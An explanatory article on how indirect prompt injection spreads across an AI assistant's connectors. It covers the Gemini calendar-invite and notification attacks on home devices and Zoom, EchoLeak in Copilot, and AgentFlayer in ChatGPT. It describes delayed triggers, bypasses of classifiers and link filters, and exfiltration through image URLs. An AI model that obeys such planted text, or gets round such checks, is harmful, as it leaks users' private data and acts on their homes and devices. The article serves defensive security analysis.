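# How an attack on an AI assistant spreads across a user's connected apps and devices

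## How a connected assistant becomes a path between apps

An AI assistant uses a large language model to read a user's data and act for the user through other software. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all work this way. Users link them to email, calendars, shared files, code repositories, payment accounts and the lights or heating at home. Each link is called a connector, though vendors also use the terms app, extension, plugin or agent.

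Connectors are most useful in combination. A user can ask the assistant to find last week's invoice in the mailbox and add a calendar reminder for the day it falls due. But if an attacker can get text to the assistant through one connector, the assistant may mistake that text for an instruction and carry it out through another. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a calendar invitation to control home appliances in this way. The attack needs no stolen password because the assistant acts with access the user has already granted, as it does for harmless requests.

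### What happens to a question about the calendar

Suppose the user types "What is on my calendar tomorrow?" The model cannot look, because all it does is generate text. The application around it therefore supplies a list of tools, which are functions that the model can call for by name. Two guides for developers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, set out practically the same loop:

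1. The application sends the model the user's question together with the list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. A calendar connector might offer one that lists the events between two dates.
2. The model outputs a tool call instead of an answer. It consists of the function's name and the arguments, here tomorrow's date.
3. The application's code runs the function against the calendar service and gets the events back.
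4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original question, the tool call and the text that the calendar returned.
5. The model writes an answer or outputs another tool call, in which case the application goes round again.

According to Anthropic, "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code carries out every calendar action, based on text that the model wrote.

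Step 4 matters most to an attacker because it puts text from the calendar alongside the user's words in the model's context, the single sequence of text the model works from. Anthropic's format places the tool result in a message with the user's role, inside a block that marks it as a tool result. OpenAI gives tool results their own type and advises developers to return a plain string, which the model interprets "as needed".

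Whoever sends a calendar invitation writes its title, location and description. If the calendar lists invitations before the user accepts them, a stranger who knows the user's email address can put text of their choosing into the model's context, a few lines below the user's question. The application labels the user's question and the tool result, but the labels are also text for the model to process, and nothing forces the model to treat the words in a tool result as information rather than instructions.

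### Connectors, tokens and the common standard

A connector also needs permission to access the user's account. When a user connects a calendar, the calendar service typically has them sign in and approve a list of permissions. It then issues the assistant an access token, a credential that lets the assistant into the account without the user's password. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading events but not deleting them.

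Vendors used to build connectors in their own ways, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. A developer can write one connector and offer it to every assistant that supports MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory of connectors lists more than 950 MCP servers and that millions of people use them every day. In their July announcement of the protocol's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for their main developer kits. Download counts include automated builds, so that figure is better evidence of developers' interest than of the number of users.

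In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the assistant application, and each server offers the tools of one connector. The host runs a separate client to talk to each server. A tool can return just a few lines of text. In the weather example in the MCP specification (2026), the client asks for the weather in New York and gets back a short text with the temperature and sky conditions.

The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep connectors apart. Under its architecture rules, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, so the calendar server cannot open the mailbox. Its authorization rules also keep tokens separate. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and a client must not send it any others, so a thief who stole the calendar's token could not read mail with it.

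These barriers separate the servers from one another, but the attack passes through the host. Under the same architecture rules, the host holds the full conversation and combines context from all its clients. Text from the calendar server enters that shared context, the model outputs a call to a mail tool, and the host passes the call to the mail server with the mail server's own token. The calendar's text thus triggers an action in the mailbox even though every server follows the rules.

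The mail server is also unlikely to detect the attack. The sample request in the announcement of the Model Context Protocol includes the protocol version, the tool's name and arguments, and the client application's name, but has no field for the text that led the model to make the call. A call caused by a stranger's invitation can therefore look identical to the server to one the user wanted.

Scopes limit what a connection can do, and under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients should request only the scopes they need. In practice the limit can be loose. If the server does not name the scopes for a request, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported, though developers are meant to keep that list to the minimum for basic functions. When the assistant later attempts something its token does not cover, the client can request a new token that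 combines the earlier scopes with the extra ones, so a connection that began with read access can gain write access. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and connectors that run locally on the user's computer take their credentials from that computer's environment instead.

The user may also be able to stop a bad tool call. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically based on its context and the user's prompts, but it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Many products implement this as a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the assistant carries it out. The specification uses the word "should", which marks a recommendation in a technical standard, so each vendor decides which actions require confirmation.

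### Instructions from a stranger

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an assistant reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user had given them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with coining the broader term, prompt injection, in September 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a chatbot to break its rules. In the indirect form, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker plants text in a web page, document or email and waits for an assistant to fetch it. One poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant reads it, with no further work by the attacker.

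Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating commands from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but in his view they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does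 not make. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that good practice eliminated SQL injection from well-built websites.

Not every injection works, because results vary from one run to the next and vendors train their models to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues therefore treat getting text into the context as only the start of an attack, and count overcoming a refusal as a separate stage. They also point out that the attacker can often skip that stage, because a model has no reason to refuse something it would normally do. This is a particularly serious problem for connected assistants, since users routinely ask them to search a mailbox, open a link, delete an event or switch on the heating. These actions become harmful when an attacker requests them instead of the user, and the model has only the text to judge who made the request.

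An older computer security term for a program in this position is "confused deputy". The program has legitimate rights, and someone without those rights tricks it into using them on their behalf. Suppose a program can write to a company's billing records and lets any employee choose the file where it saves a report. An employee who isn't allowed to open the billing records chooses them as the destination, and the program overwrites them. The program did what it was built to do, but it used its own rights where it should have checked the employee's.

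A programmer can repair that program by adding the check. An assistant is harder to repair because the check depends on knowing who made the request, and the model processes the user's requests and the stranger's in the same context before it outputs a tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. This is too pessimistic as a prediction of a typical attack, since injections often fail, but it is a sensible worst case to plan for. It also lets designers focus on what the user has connected rather than on how clever the attacker's text is.

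*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes the security researcher Johann Rehberger's "AI Kill Chain", which runs from a prompt injection to a confused deputy and then to automatic tool invocation. If the application instead asks the user before it runs the call, and the user checks the request carefully and declines, the chain breaks.

### Lateral movement with and without stolen credentials

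In an ordinary network intrusion, the first machine an attacker controls is rarely the one they want. It may belong to an employee who opened a malicious attachment. The attacker searches it for saved passwords and session tokens, uses one to log in to a second machine, and repeats this until they reach the server with the valuable data. Security teams call this lateral movement. Each hop takes work and leaves signs that defenders can notice, such as a login at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar machine.

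According to Brodt and colleagues, traditional malware spreads by exploiting the network, stealing credentials or abusing trust between systems, whereas an attack on an assistant uses connections and broad permissions that the application has from the start. The user granted this access by approving each connection, so most of the work of gaining access is done before the attack begins.

Suppose the user asks about tomorrow's calendar, as in the earlier example, but an attacker wrote the description of one event. The calendar is the entry connector, through which the attacker's text reaches the assistant. The model outputs a call to search the mailbox, the target connector, instead of answering the question. The host attaches the mail token, the mail server accepts it as valid, and the messages come back into the context. The step from the calendar's text to the mail tool is the pivot. The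 attacker never sees a token, learns a password or runs a program on any of the user's machines.

To steal the messages, the attacker still needs an exit channel, a way to send data from the assistant to somewhere the attacker can read it. This is the last ingredient of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who only wants to delete an event or open a window doesn't need an exit channel.

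An attacker working through an assistant is in some ways more limited than a network intruder. An intruder with a stolen password can usually come back, try commands and see the results. Someone who sends a malicious invitation often writes it once, can't see what the assistant does, and has to wait until the user asks a question that brings the invitation into the context. Even then, the attacker can do only what the assistant's tools and scopes allow. Some attacks avoid the wait for such a question by writing instructions into the assistant's long-term memory, where they take effect in every later conversation.

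Researchers use "lateral movement" for several kinds of spread, depending on which boundary the attack crosses:

- Between the tools of one assistant. In Gemini, for instance, a central model plans the task and calls on separate agents for mail, calendar, files and home devices, as Nassi and colleagues describe it. Text that arrives through one agent takes over the central model's context and sets another agent going.
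- From the assistant to other apps on the same device. Here the assistant uses permissions that the operating system gave it to open, say, a video-call app or the web browser. The user need never have connected that app to the assistant.
- From one user's assistant to another's. Morris-II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious instructions into outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants read them in turn.

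Papers differ in what they count as "on-device" movement. Nassi and colleagues coined "on-device lateral movement" for an attack's escape from the assistant into other apps, and contrast it with the "off-device" spread of Morris-II. Brodt and colleagues also count movement between the agents of a single assistant as on-device.

How common lateral movement appears depends on how it is defined. Brodt and colleagues compiled a table of thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Eleven have an entry for lateral movement, none of them from 2023. Because the table covers prominent cases, it cannot be used to estimate a rate for attacks in general. It also has no lateral movement entry for GeminiJack, a 2025 attack in which a shared document or calendar invitation caused Google's Gemini Enterprise to leak corporate data. If lateral movement includes any step from text in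 one connector to private data in another, GeminiJack probably counts, and the table understates how often such steps occur.

In the broader sense, lateral movement covers any spread between one assistant's connectors, or from the assistant to other apps on the user's devices. This definition suits a user who wants to know what a single malicious email or invitation could affect. Worms that spread from one person's assistant to another's are a separate problem, because what they can infect depends on who writes to whom as well as on what one user has connected.

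## Gemini: from a calendar invitation to home devices and phone apps

The calendar attack in the previous section comes from research on Google's Gemini. Nassi and colleagues found that the title of a single invitation could make Gemini open a window, switch on a boiler or put the user on a live video call. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025 and published them in August, after Google had added new defenses. Researchers at the security companies Miggo and SafeBreach have since found other ways to hijack the assistant.

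### The test setup

Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own Gemini accounts, so nobody else's data or home was at risk. They attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, a voice assistant that also ran on Gemini. They did not try every attack on every product. For example, they deleted calendar events through the web app and controlled home devices through the mobile app.

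The researchers assumed that the attacker is an ordinary person who knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation or an email, or share a file. This person has no inside knowledge of Gemini, expensive hardware or training in attacking machine-learning systems. The researchers wanted partly to challenge a belief in the industry that such attacks require all three. They had burglars and marketers in mind, but also a boss, a spouse or a former friend. People the victim already knows have an advantage, because Google Calendar can treat their invitations differently from a stranger's.

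The attack still doesn't start until the user asks Gemini about meetings or emails. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim need not do anything and "one-click" if the victim must take one action. Nassi and colleagues call this one "1/2-click" because, they argue, the average user checks meetings or emails several times a day. The label is fair for someone who checks them through Gemini, but someone who opens the calendar app instead never triggers the attack.

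Most of the attacks were placed in the titles of calendar invitations, and two were in email subject lines. The researchers also list shared documents as a third kind of content, with much weaker evidence. Their summary table gives a Google Doc as the source for four scenarios, but in the text they attribute three of those to invitation titles and describe no demonstration of the fourth.

### How a calendar title reaches the home controls

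Gemini's central model, which Nassi and colleagues call the orchestrator, plans each task and calls on separate agents. The calendar agent could list, create and delete events, and the Google Home agent could operate lights, thermostats and locks.

Two rules were meant to stop an attack from spreading between agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent itself. Each agent's context was also private, so other agents could not see the material it was working on. But an agent has to return its output to the orchestrator, and when the user asks about meetings, that output includes their titles. Anyone who writes a meeting title can therefore get text into the context of the orchestrator, which can start all the other agents.

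There was a further obstacle. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up by Or Yair, who also worked on the original study, Gemini prevented an injection from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got around this by delaying the action until the user's next message, a technique that Johann Rehberger had already published. The attack on the windows went like this:

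1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation. Its title contains an instruction to open the window, with a condition attached: Gemini should wait until the user says something like "thanks".
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. The orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which fetches the events.
3. The calendar agent returns the list to the orchestrator, including the attacker's title. Gemini answers the question, and the window stays shut.
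4. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator processes this new message together with the earlier conversation, which still contains the title, and starts the Google Home agent.
5. The Google Home agent opens the window.

This sequence breaks neither rule. The orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, as the design requires, and the calendar agent never communicates with it. The instruction came from the invitation's title one turn earlier, and the user then only said thanks. Because the action comes straight after the user's message, it looks like a response to a request.

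The delay also hides the cause from the victim, who has already received an answer about their meetings and has no obvious reason to connect an open window with a calendar invitation.

### What the attacker could reach from the calendar

In the simplest attacks, the invitation only changed Gemini's answers. Google Assistant read out an abusive message when the user asked about meetings. In another test, when the user thanked Gemini, it recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it.

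The researchers use "tool misuse" for attacks that turn an agent's own tools against the user. When asked to read the week's events, Gemini deleted one of them at random. The researchers also made it add events. The calendar was both the entry and the target connector, so barriers between agents were irrelevant.

The researchers use the term "automatic agent invocation" for attacks like the one on the window, in which text from one agent leads the orchestrator to start another. They also turned on the boiler and the lights this way. An attacker limited to the calendar agent could only disrupt the victim's schedule. Starting the Google Home agent let the attacker control the home as well.

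Finally, "automatic app invocation" extends the attack from Gemini to other apps on the phone. On Android, Gemini has a Utilities agent that can open web addresses and launch other apps, which have their own permissions. One invitation caused Gemini to open a link to a Zoom meeting that the researchers controlled, and the phone streamed video of the user into it. An email subject line had the same effect. In other tests, Gemini opened the researchers' web page in the phone's browser. The page's server recorded the phone's IP address, which the researchers used to estimate its location, and the visit also started a file download.

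An attacker can also use the browser to send data out. The researchers sent two invitations, one to make Gemini compose a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings and the other to make it open that address. The request that reached the outside server contained six titles. They extracted the subject of an email in a similar way. Titles and subject lines can be sensitive, but the researchers did not show Gemini sending out the full text of a message.

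The attack could launch apps only on Android because it relied on the operating system's permission for Gemini to open them. A user who checked only the services linked to Gemini would therefore underestimate what an attacker could reach.

### Which scenarios the researchers demonstrated

Nassi and colleagues count fourteen demonstrated scenarios but describe demonstrations of only eleven. The table below shows the evidence for each scenario and the researchers' risk rating.

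| Scenario | Kind of attack | Evidence | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out an abusive message | Changes Gemini's answer | Demonstrated | High |
| Recommending a project as spam | Changes Gemini's answer | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Offering a phishing link | Changes Gemini's answer | Argued from the spam test | Very high |
| Storing disinformation in memory | Changes long-term memory | Cited from earlier work | Low |
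| Deleting or adding events | Misuses the calendar agent | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Opening windows | Starts another agent | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Switching on the boiler | Starts another agent | Demonstrated | High |
| Turning on lights | Starts another agent | Demonstrated | High |
| Starting a file download | Opens a phone app | Demonstrated | Medium |
| Locating the user | Opens a phone app | Demonstrated | High |
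| Streaming video through Zoom | Opens a phone app | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Leaking meeting titles | Opens a phone app | Demonstrated | Very high |
| Leaking email subjects | Opens a phone app | Demonstrated | Critical |
| Spreading a worm | Opens a phone app | Argued from the email test | Critical |

The phishing scenario goes only slightly beyond the evidence. Gemini had already shown the user a link the attacker had chosen, and that link could just as easily have led to a fake login page. It remains uncertain whether the user would type in a password.

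For the memory scenario, the researchers cite Rehberger, who had already planted false information in the long-term memory of Gemini's web app. SafeBreach later disclosed that the team's own attempts had failed. The delayed trigger worked for ordinary tools but did not get Gemini to save a memory or schedule a recurring action. Yair suspected that Google applied a stricter check to those features.

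The worm is the most speculative of the three. Gemini would extract contacts from the victim's emails and send them to the attacker's server, and the attack would then generate new emails to those people containing the same instructions. The researchers demonstrated only the leak of an email subject. They did not show the attack collecting contacts or spreading between accounts, but they gave the worm the same critical rating as the video stream.

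The demonstrations also don't show how reliable the attacks were. A video proves that Gemini can follow an injected instruction, but a user's risk depends on how often it does.

### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry. They scored the scenario's impact and likelihood, then used a grid to combine the two scores into a rating from very low to critical.

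An attack's impact rating is the highest of its ratings for four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Streaming live video of the user or stealing their emails counts as a critical loss of privacy, stealing calendar events as a severe one, and finding the user's approximate location as a moderate one. The attack on the boiler is rated moderate for its effect on the home.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. They are the equipment, expertise and prior knowledge that the attack requires, the preparation time, the window of opportunity and the interaction needed from the user. As the text describes it, a typical attack needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day's work (3). It can happen at any time (3) and depends on a question that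 the user asks often (2). The average is therefore

(3 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". Every scenario except phishing falls into that category, so the differences between the ratings come almost entirely from impact.

The main result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the text lists only ten of the fourteen, or 71%, at those levels (four critical, two very high and four high). The difference may arise because the summary table gives the Zoom attack two rows, and eleven rows out of fifteen would be 73%. The rating for disinformation is also slightly inconsistent, because the researchers rate the risk as low but the text gives it a minor impact, which would make it a medium risk on the grid.

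These slips matter little, and a modest change in the scores would not change the overall result. The same ten threats would still rate high or above if every attack were "likely" instead of "very likely", and six would if every attack were only "moderately likely".

A more serious weakness is that none of the six factors measures how often the injection works. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would receive the same likelihood score as one that always succeeds, if both were equally easy to prepare. The score is more useful for judging how easy the attack is to attempt than how likely it is to cause harm.

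The researchers also estimated that a package of defenses would leave every threat rated between very low and medium. The package combines isolation between agents, limits on chains of tool calls, checks on inputs and outputs, confirmations, and a comparison of Gemini's behavior with and without the outside content. They reached these ratings by rescoring the six factors, reasoning that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. They did not build the package and repeat the attacks.

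The new scores average 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and make the attacks "moderately likely". Six threats, including the video stream and the open window, would then be rated high again. The estimate would no longer hold if, for example, attackers could use clever wording instead of the GPU cluster.

Isolation may not add much protection either. Nassi and colleagues recommend that agents share only their output with the orchestrator and be unable to start one another. Gemini already followed both rules when the delayed attack succeeded.

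### Google's first round of fixes

The researchers sent Google a detailed report and videos on February 22, 2025, through its bug bounty program, which rewards people who report security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses and met with the researchers in March. On June 26 it gave them a statement to include in the paper. In it, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video, and credits the researchers with helping it find and stop a new kind of attack.

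Google described three main changes. Gemini would ask for explicit approval before sensitive operations, including those that cross between applications or control devices. It would handle suspicious links more strictly, and classifiers would filter out malicious instructions in the content it reads. Google tested these changes internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defenses held.

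Google had already begun some of this work. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, which its security team published on June 13, 2025, names emails, documents, and calendar invites as possible carriers of hidden instructions. Nassi and colleagues note that the defenses in that post were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

In his follow-up, Yair tried the delayed trigger again, and Gemini refused every time. This is outside evidence that the fix worked against the original technique.

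### When an invitation gets onto the calendar

An invitation can hijack Gemini through Google Calendar only if it appears there. Users can set the calendar to add all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those they have responded to by email.

Google introduced the middle option in 2022. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known senders as people who are in the user's company domain, are in the user's contacts or have interacted with the user before. Invitations from anyone else still arrive by email but do not appear on the calendar until the user accepts them.

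Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default setting, which they saw as an advantage for the attacker. The default now appears to be stricter than they assumed. Brown University tells its staff that "Only if the sender is known" is the new default and warns them against changing it back. According to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page updated in September 2026, the default is also to add invitations automatically only from senders the user has dealt with before. But this may not be true of every calendar. Captain (2026) wrote in January, in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, that Google Calendar often adds invitations as soon as they arrive.

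The known-senders setting blocks complete strangers, which makes mass attacks through the calendar harder. It does much less against the boss, spouse or former friend in the researchers' threat model, or against a criminal who has taken over a colleague's account, because all of them probably count as known. The setting may also put some users off because, as 9to5Google reports, senders may discover that they are not in the user's contacts.

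For the best protection, Captain recommends the strictest setting, which keeps invitations off the calendar until the user responds. But the invitation still arrives in the mailbox, which Gemini can also read, and Nassi and colleagues started their Zoom attack from an email subject line as well as from an invitation.

### Miggo: the calendar as the way in and the way out

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack that began with an invitation, this time with the instructions in the event's description. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarized the user's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer.

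The new event carried the summary to the attacker. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Miggo's report that the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", and so could open it and read the summary. In other organizations, the same instructions might have created an event that only the victim could see. The attack therefore best suited someone inside the victim's organization, or an outsider who had taken over an account there. Such a sender would also satisfy the known-senders setting, since Google counts everyone in the same company domain as known.

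This attack needed much less than the attack on the windows because the calendar was the entry connector, the target connector and the exit channel. The attacker didn't have to start another agent or open an app. Stricter handling of web links did not block the attack because the data never passed through a link. An attacker could still have stolen the details of private meetings from a user who had connected only a calendar to Gemini and had no smart devices or Android phone.

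The attack was also hard to recognize from its wording, because summarizing a day's meetings and creating an event are ordinary requests. Miggo argues that filtering for suspicious patterns is inadequate when the text is something a user might plausibly ask. A filter would need to account for who wrote the request and who could read the new event. According to Android Authority, Miggo said the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier calendar research. Google confirmed the flaw and added further protections.

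Researchers found other leaks in Gemini products during the same period. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) records flaws reported in September 2025 that exposed users' saved information and location. GeminiJack, the attack on Gemini Enterprise mentioned in the previous section, followed in December. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) lists Gmail, Calendar and Docs among the exposed services. Google fixed the flaws in both cases, and neither record reports an actual theft of data. The findings are evidence of what an attacker could have done before the fixes, but do not establish that criminals were using the same methods.

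### Phone notifications as a new way in

Nassi and colleagues had predicted that attackers would move beyond invitations and emails. They warned about assistants that summarize incoming notifications automatically, because an attack on one wouldn't require the user to ask a question. They also described "digital mines", such as a restaurant listing on Google Maps whose name contains hidden instructions. Anyone who asked Gemini for a place to eat nearby might then bring the attacker's text into the conversation. They demonstrated neither attack, but Yair later developed one that used notifications.

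His follow-up targeted Gemini's voice assistant on Android. The Utilities agent, which opened Zoom and the browser in the first study, can also read the phone's notifications aloud, so a WhatsApp message, text message or Slack post can be a source of untrusted text. Calendar settings don't protect against this, and the attacker only needs to make a notification appear on the victim's phone. The user still has to ask Gemini to read the notifications, which people are especially likely to do when their hands are busy, such as when driving.

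Even without a tool call, the attacker could exploit the victim's trust in other people. Yair made Gemini announce a fake message from the victim's manager. He could also attribute a fake message to one of the victim's real contacts without knowing the contact's name in advance. A driver who hears the message read aloud can't easily check the screen for it.

To operate other tools, Yair had to get past the defense that had stopped the delayed trigger. He made the conversation appear to contain the user's consent to an action when the user believed they were answering a different question. This restored most of the effects from the first study, including the Zoom stream and control of windows, boilers and lights. For the Zoom demonstration, he simulated a trusted website by configuring the test phone to direct its domain to a local server. The video still shows that Gemini would open the app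 through an address it treated as safe.

Yair's list of restored effects does not include leaking emails or meeting titles through the browser. Gemini now appeared to refuse web addresses with extra data attached, which the first study had used to leak the titles. Google's work on links may therefore have blocked this method, even though it did not prevent the Zoom launch.

The new technique also succeeded where the first study had failed. Yair got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. He argues that a notification on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's tablet, computer or smart speaker, because the memory belongs to the user's Google account. He demonstrated the saved memory and the scheduled task but does not describe a test on a second device.

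SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on August 17, 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the first set of fixes. Yair describes working out how the new defense behaved by trial and error, without the heavy computing that Nassi and colleagues had included in their estimate for a well-defended system. His success suggests that they overestimated the resources an attacker would need, though it does not directly refute their estimate, because Google's defenses were not identical to the package they scored.

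On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach, which published the details in June 2026, describes no retest of its own, so the evidence that this second fix worked is Google's confirmation. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

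## ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot: from one email or file to other private data

Most of the Gemini attacks made the assistant take an action, such as opening a window or launching an app. An assistant that mainly searches and answers questions can also leak private data. A single message from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential material from an employee's files and chats, even though Copilot could not send an email on its own in early 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

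An attacker's reach is all the data and actions available to them after they hijack the assistant. An assistant that can search a user's data gives the attacker wide reach, even if it can't change anything. To steal what the assistant finds, the attacker also needs an exit channel, and during 2025 researchers found several in Copilot and ChatGPT. Most used a web address. When a browser or assistant requests a page or an image, it sends the full address to the website, which usually keeps a log. If the assistant has put a password into the address, whoever runs the website can read it in the log.

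### EchoLeak: one email and everything Copilot could search

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on June 11 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

Copilot answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation. The application first searches for material relevant to the question, then puts the passages it finds into the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists what the search covered: the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Most of this material comes from inside the organization, but anyone can send an email. The attack used that opening:

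1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text and contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. The search returns passages from internal documents and, along with them, part of the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
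4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request delivers the information to the attacker's server.

The attack fails at step 2 if the search doesn't return the email. A short email on one subject would match only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that covered many common workplace topics. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various subjects, but gives no success rate.

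*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the researchers described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question. This is roughly what Nassi and colleagues called "1/2-click" in their work on Gemini.

According to Ravia, the attacker could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organization. At any one moment, the context holds much less than Copilot can search. In the attack he describes, Copilot fetches private documents because of the employee's question, not the email, and the email's instructions apply to whatever is already in the context. The attacker might therefore get little of interest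 from a question about parental leave, but might get the terms of a planned acquisition if the employee asks about it. The email stays in the mailbox, so every later question that retrieves it gives the attacker another chance.

In the attack on the windows, text from the calendar caused a call to a different tool. EchoLeak did not require this step because one search already covered mail, files and chats. Copilot put passages from all three into the same context, although an administrator might think of them as separate stores with separate risks.

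An earlier Copilot flaw did involve a simple pivot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link. The information leaked only if the user clicked the link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

### How the data got past Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft had several safeguards in place when Aim Labs tested EchoLeak. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming content. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. The browser could load images only from approved sites. Copilot also normally cited the emails and documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee.

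Aim Labs got past all of them. It worded the email as though the instructions were meant for a human reader, used link formats that the filter did not recognize, and told the assistant not to cite the email. The list of approved sites was harder to bypass, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on it that would fetch an outside address for anyone. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's.

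Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, his term for a system that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral suggest, for instance, that Copilot should not use emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They also include a table that matches other defenses to the steps of the attack. They worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack, so the table lists defenses that should help but that they did not test.

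Ravia knew of no setting that companies could have used at the time to prevent the attack, but Microsoft's fix required nothing from customers. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft began to strip the troublesome link formats and offered ways to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's answers.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record. Both considered the flaw easy to exploit over a network, with a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also assumed that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker can alter some data. The first assumption fits EchoLeak well, since an email could expose documents stored elsewhere.

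There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in the public record. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use.

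### AgentFlayer: from an uploaded file to Google Drive

AgentFlayer, an attack on ChatGPT that the security company Zenity published in August 2025, let the attacker choose what to steal, whereas in EchoLeak the user's question largely determined this. OpenAI had recently added connectors to ChatGPT for Google Drive, SharePoint, GitHub and other services.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* begins with a document containing instructions in tiny white type. The victim uploads it to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Google Drive for API keys, which are credentials that programs use to log in to online services. It then puts the keys into the address of an image, which the victim's browser loads.

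Here, text from one source does cause a tool call to another, and the search is unrelated to the user's request. The attacker can ask for keys, contracts, bank statements or anything else that a search of the Drive can find. A stolen key may also give the attacker access to a service that the user never connected to ChatGPT.

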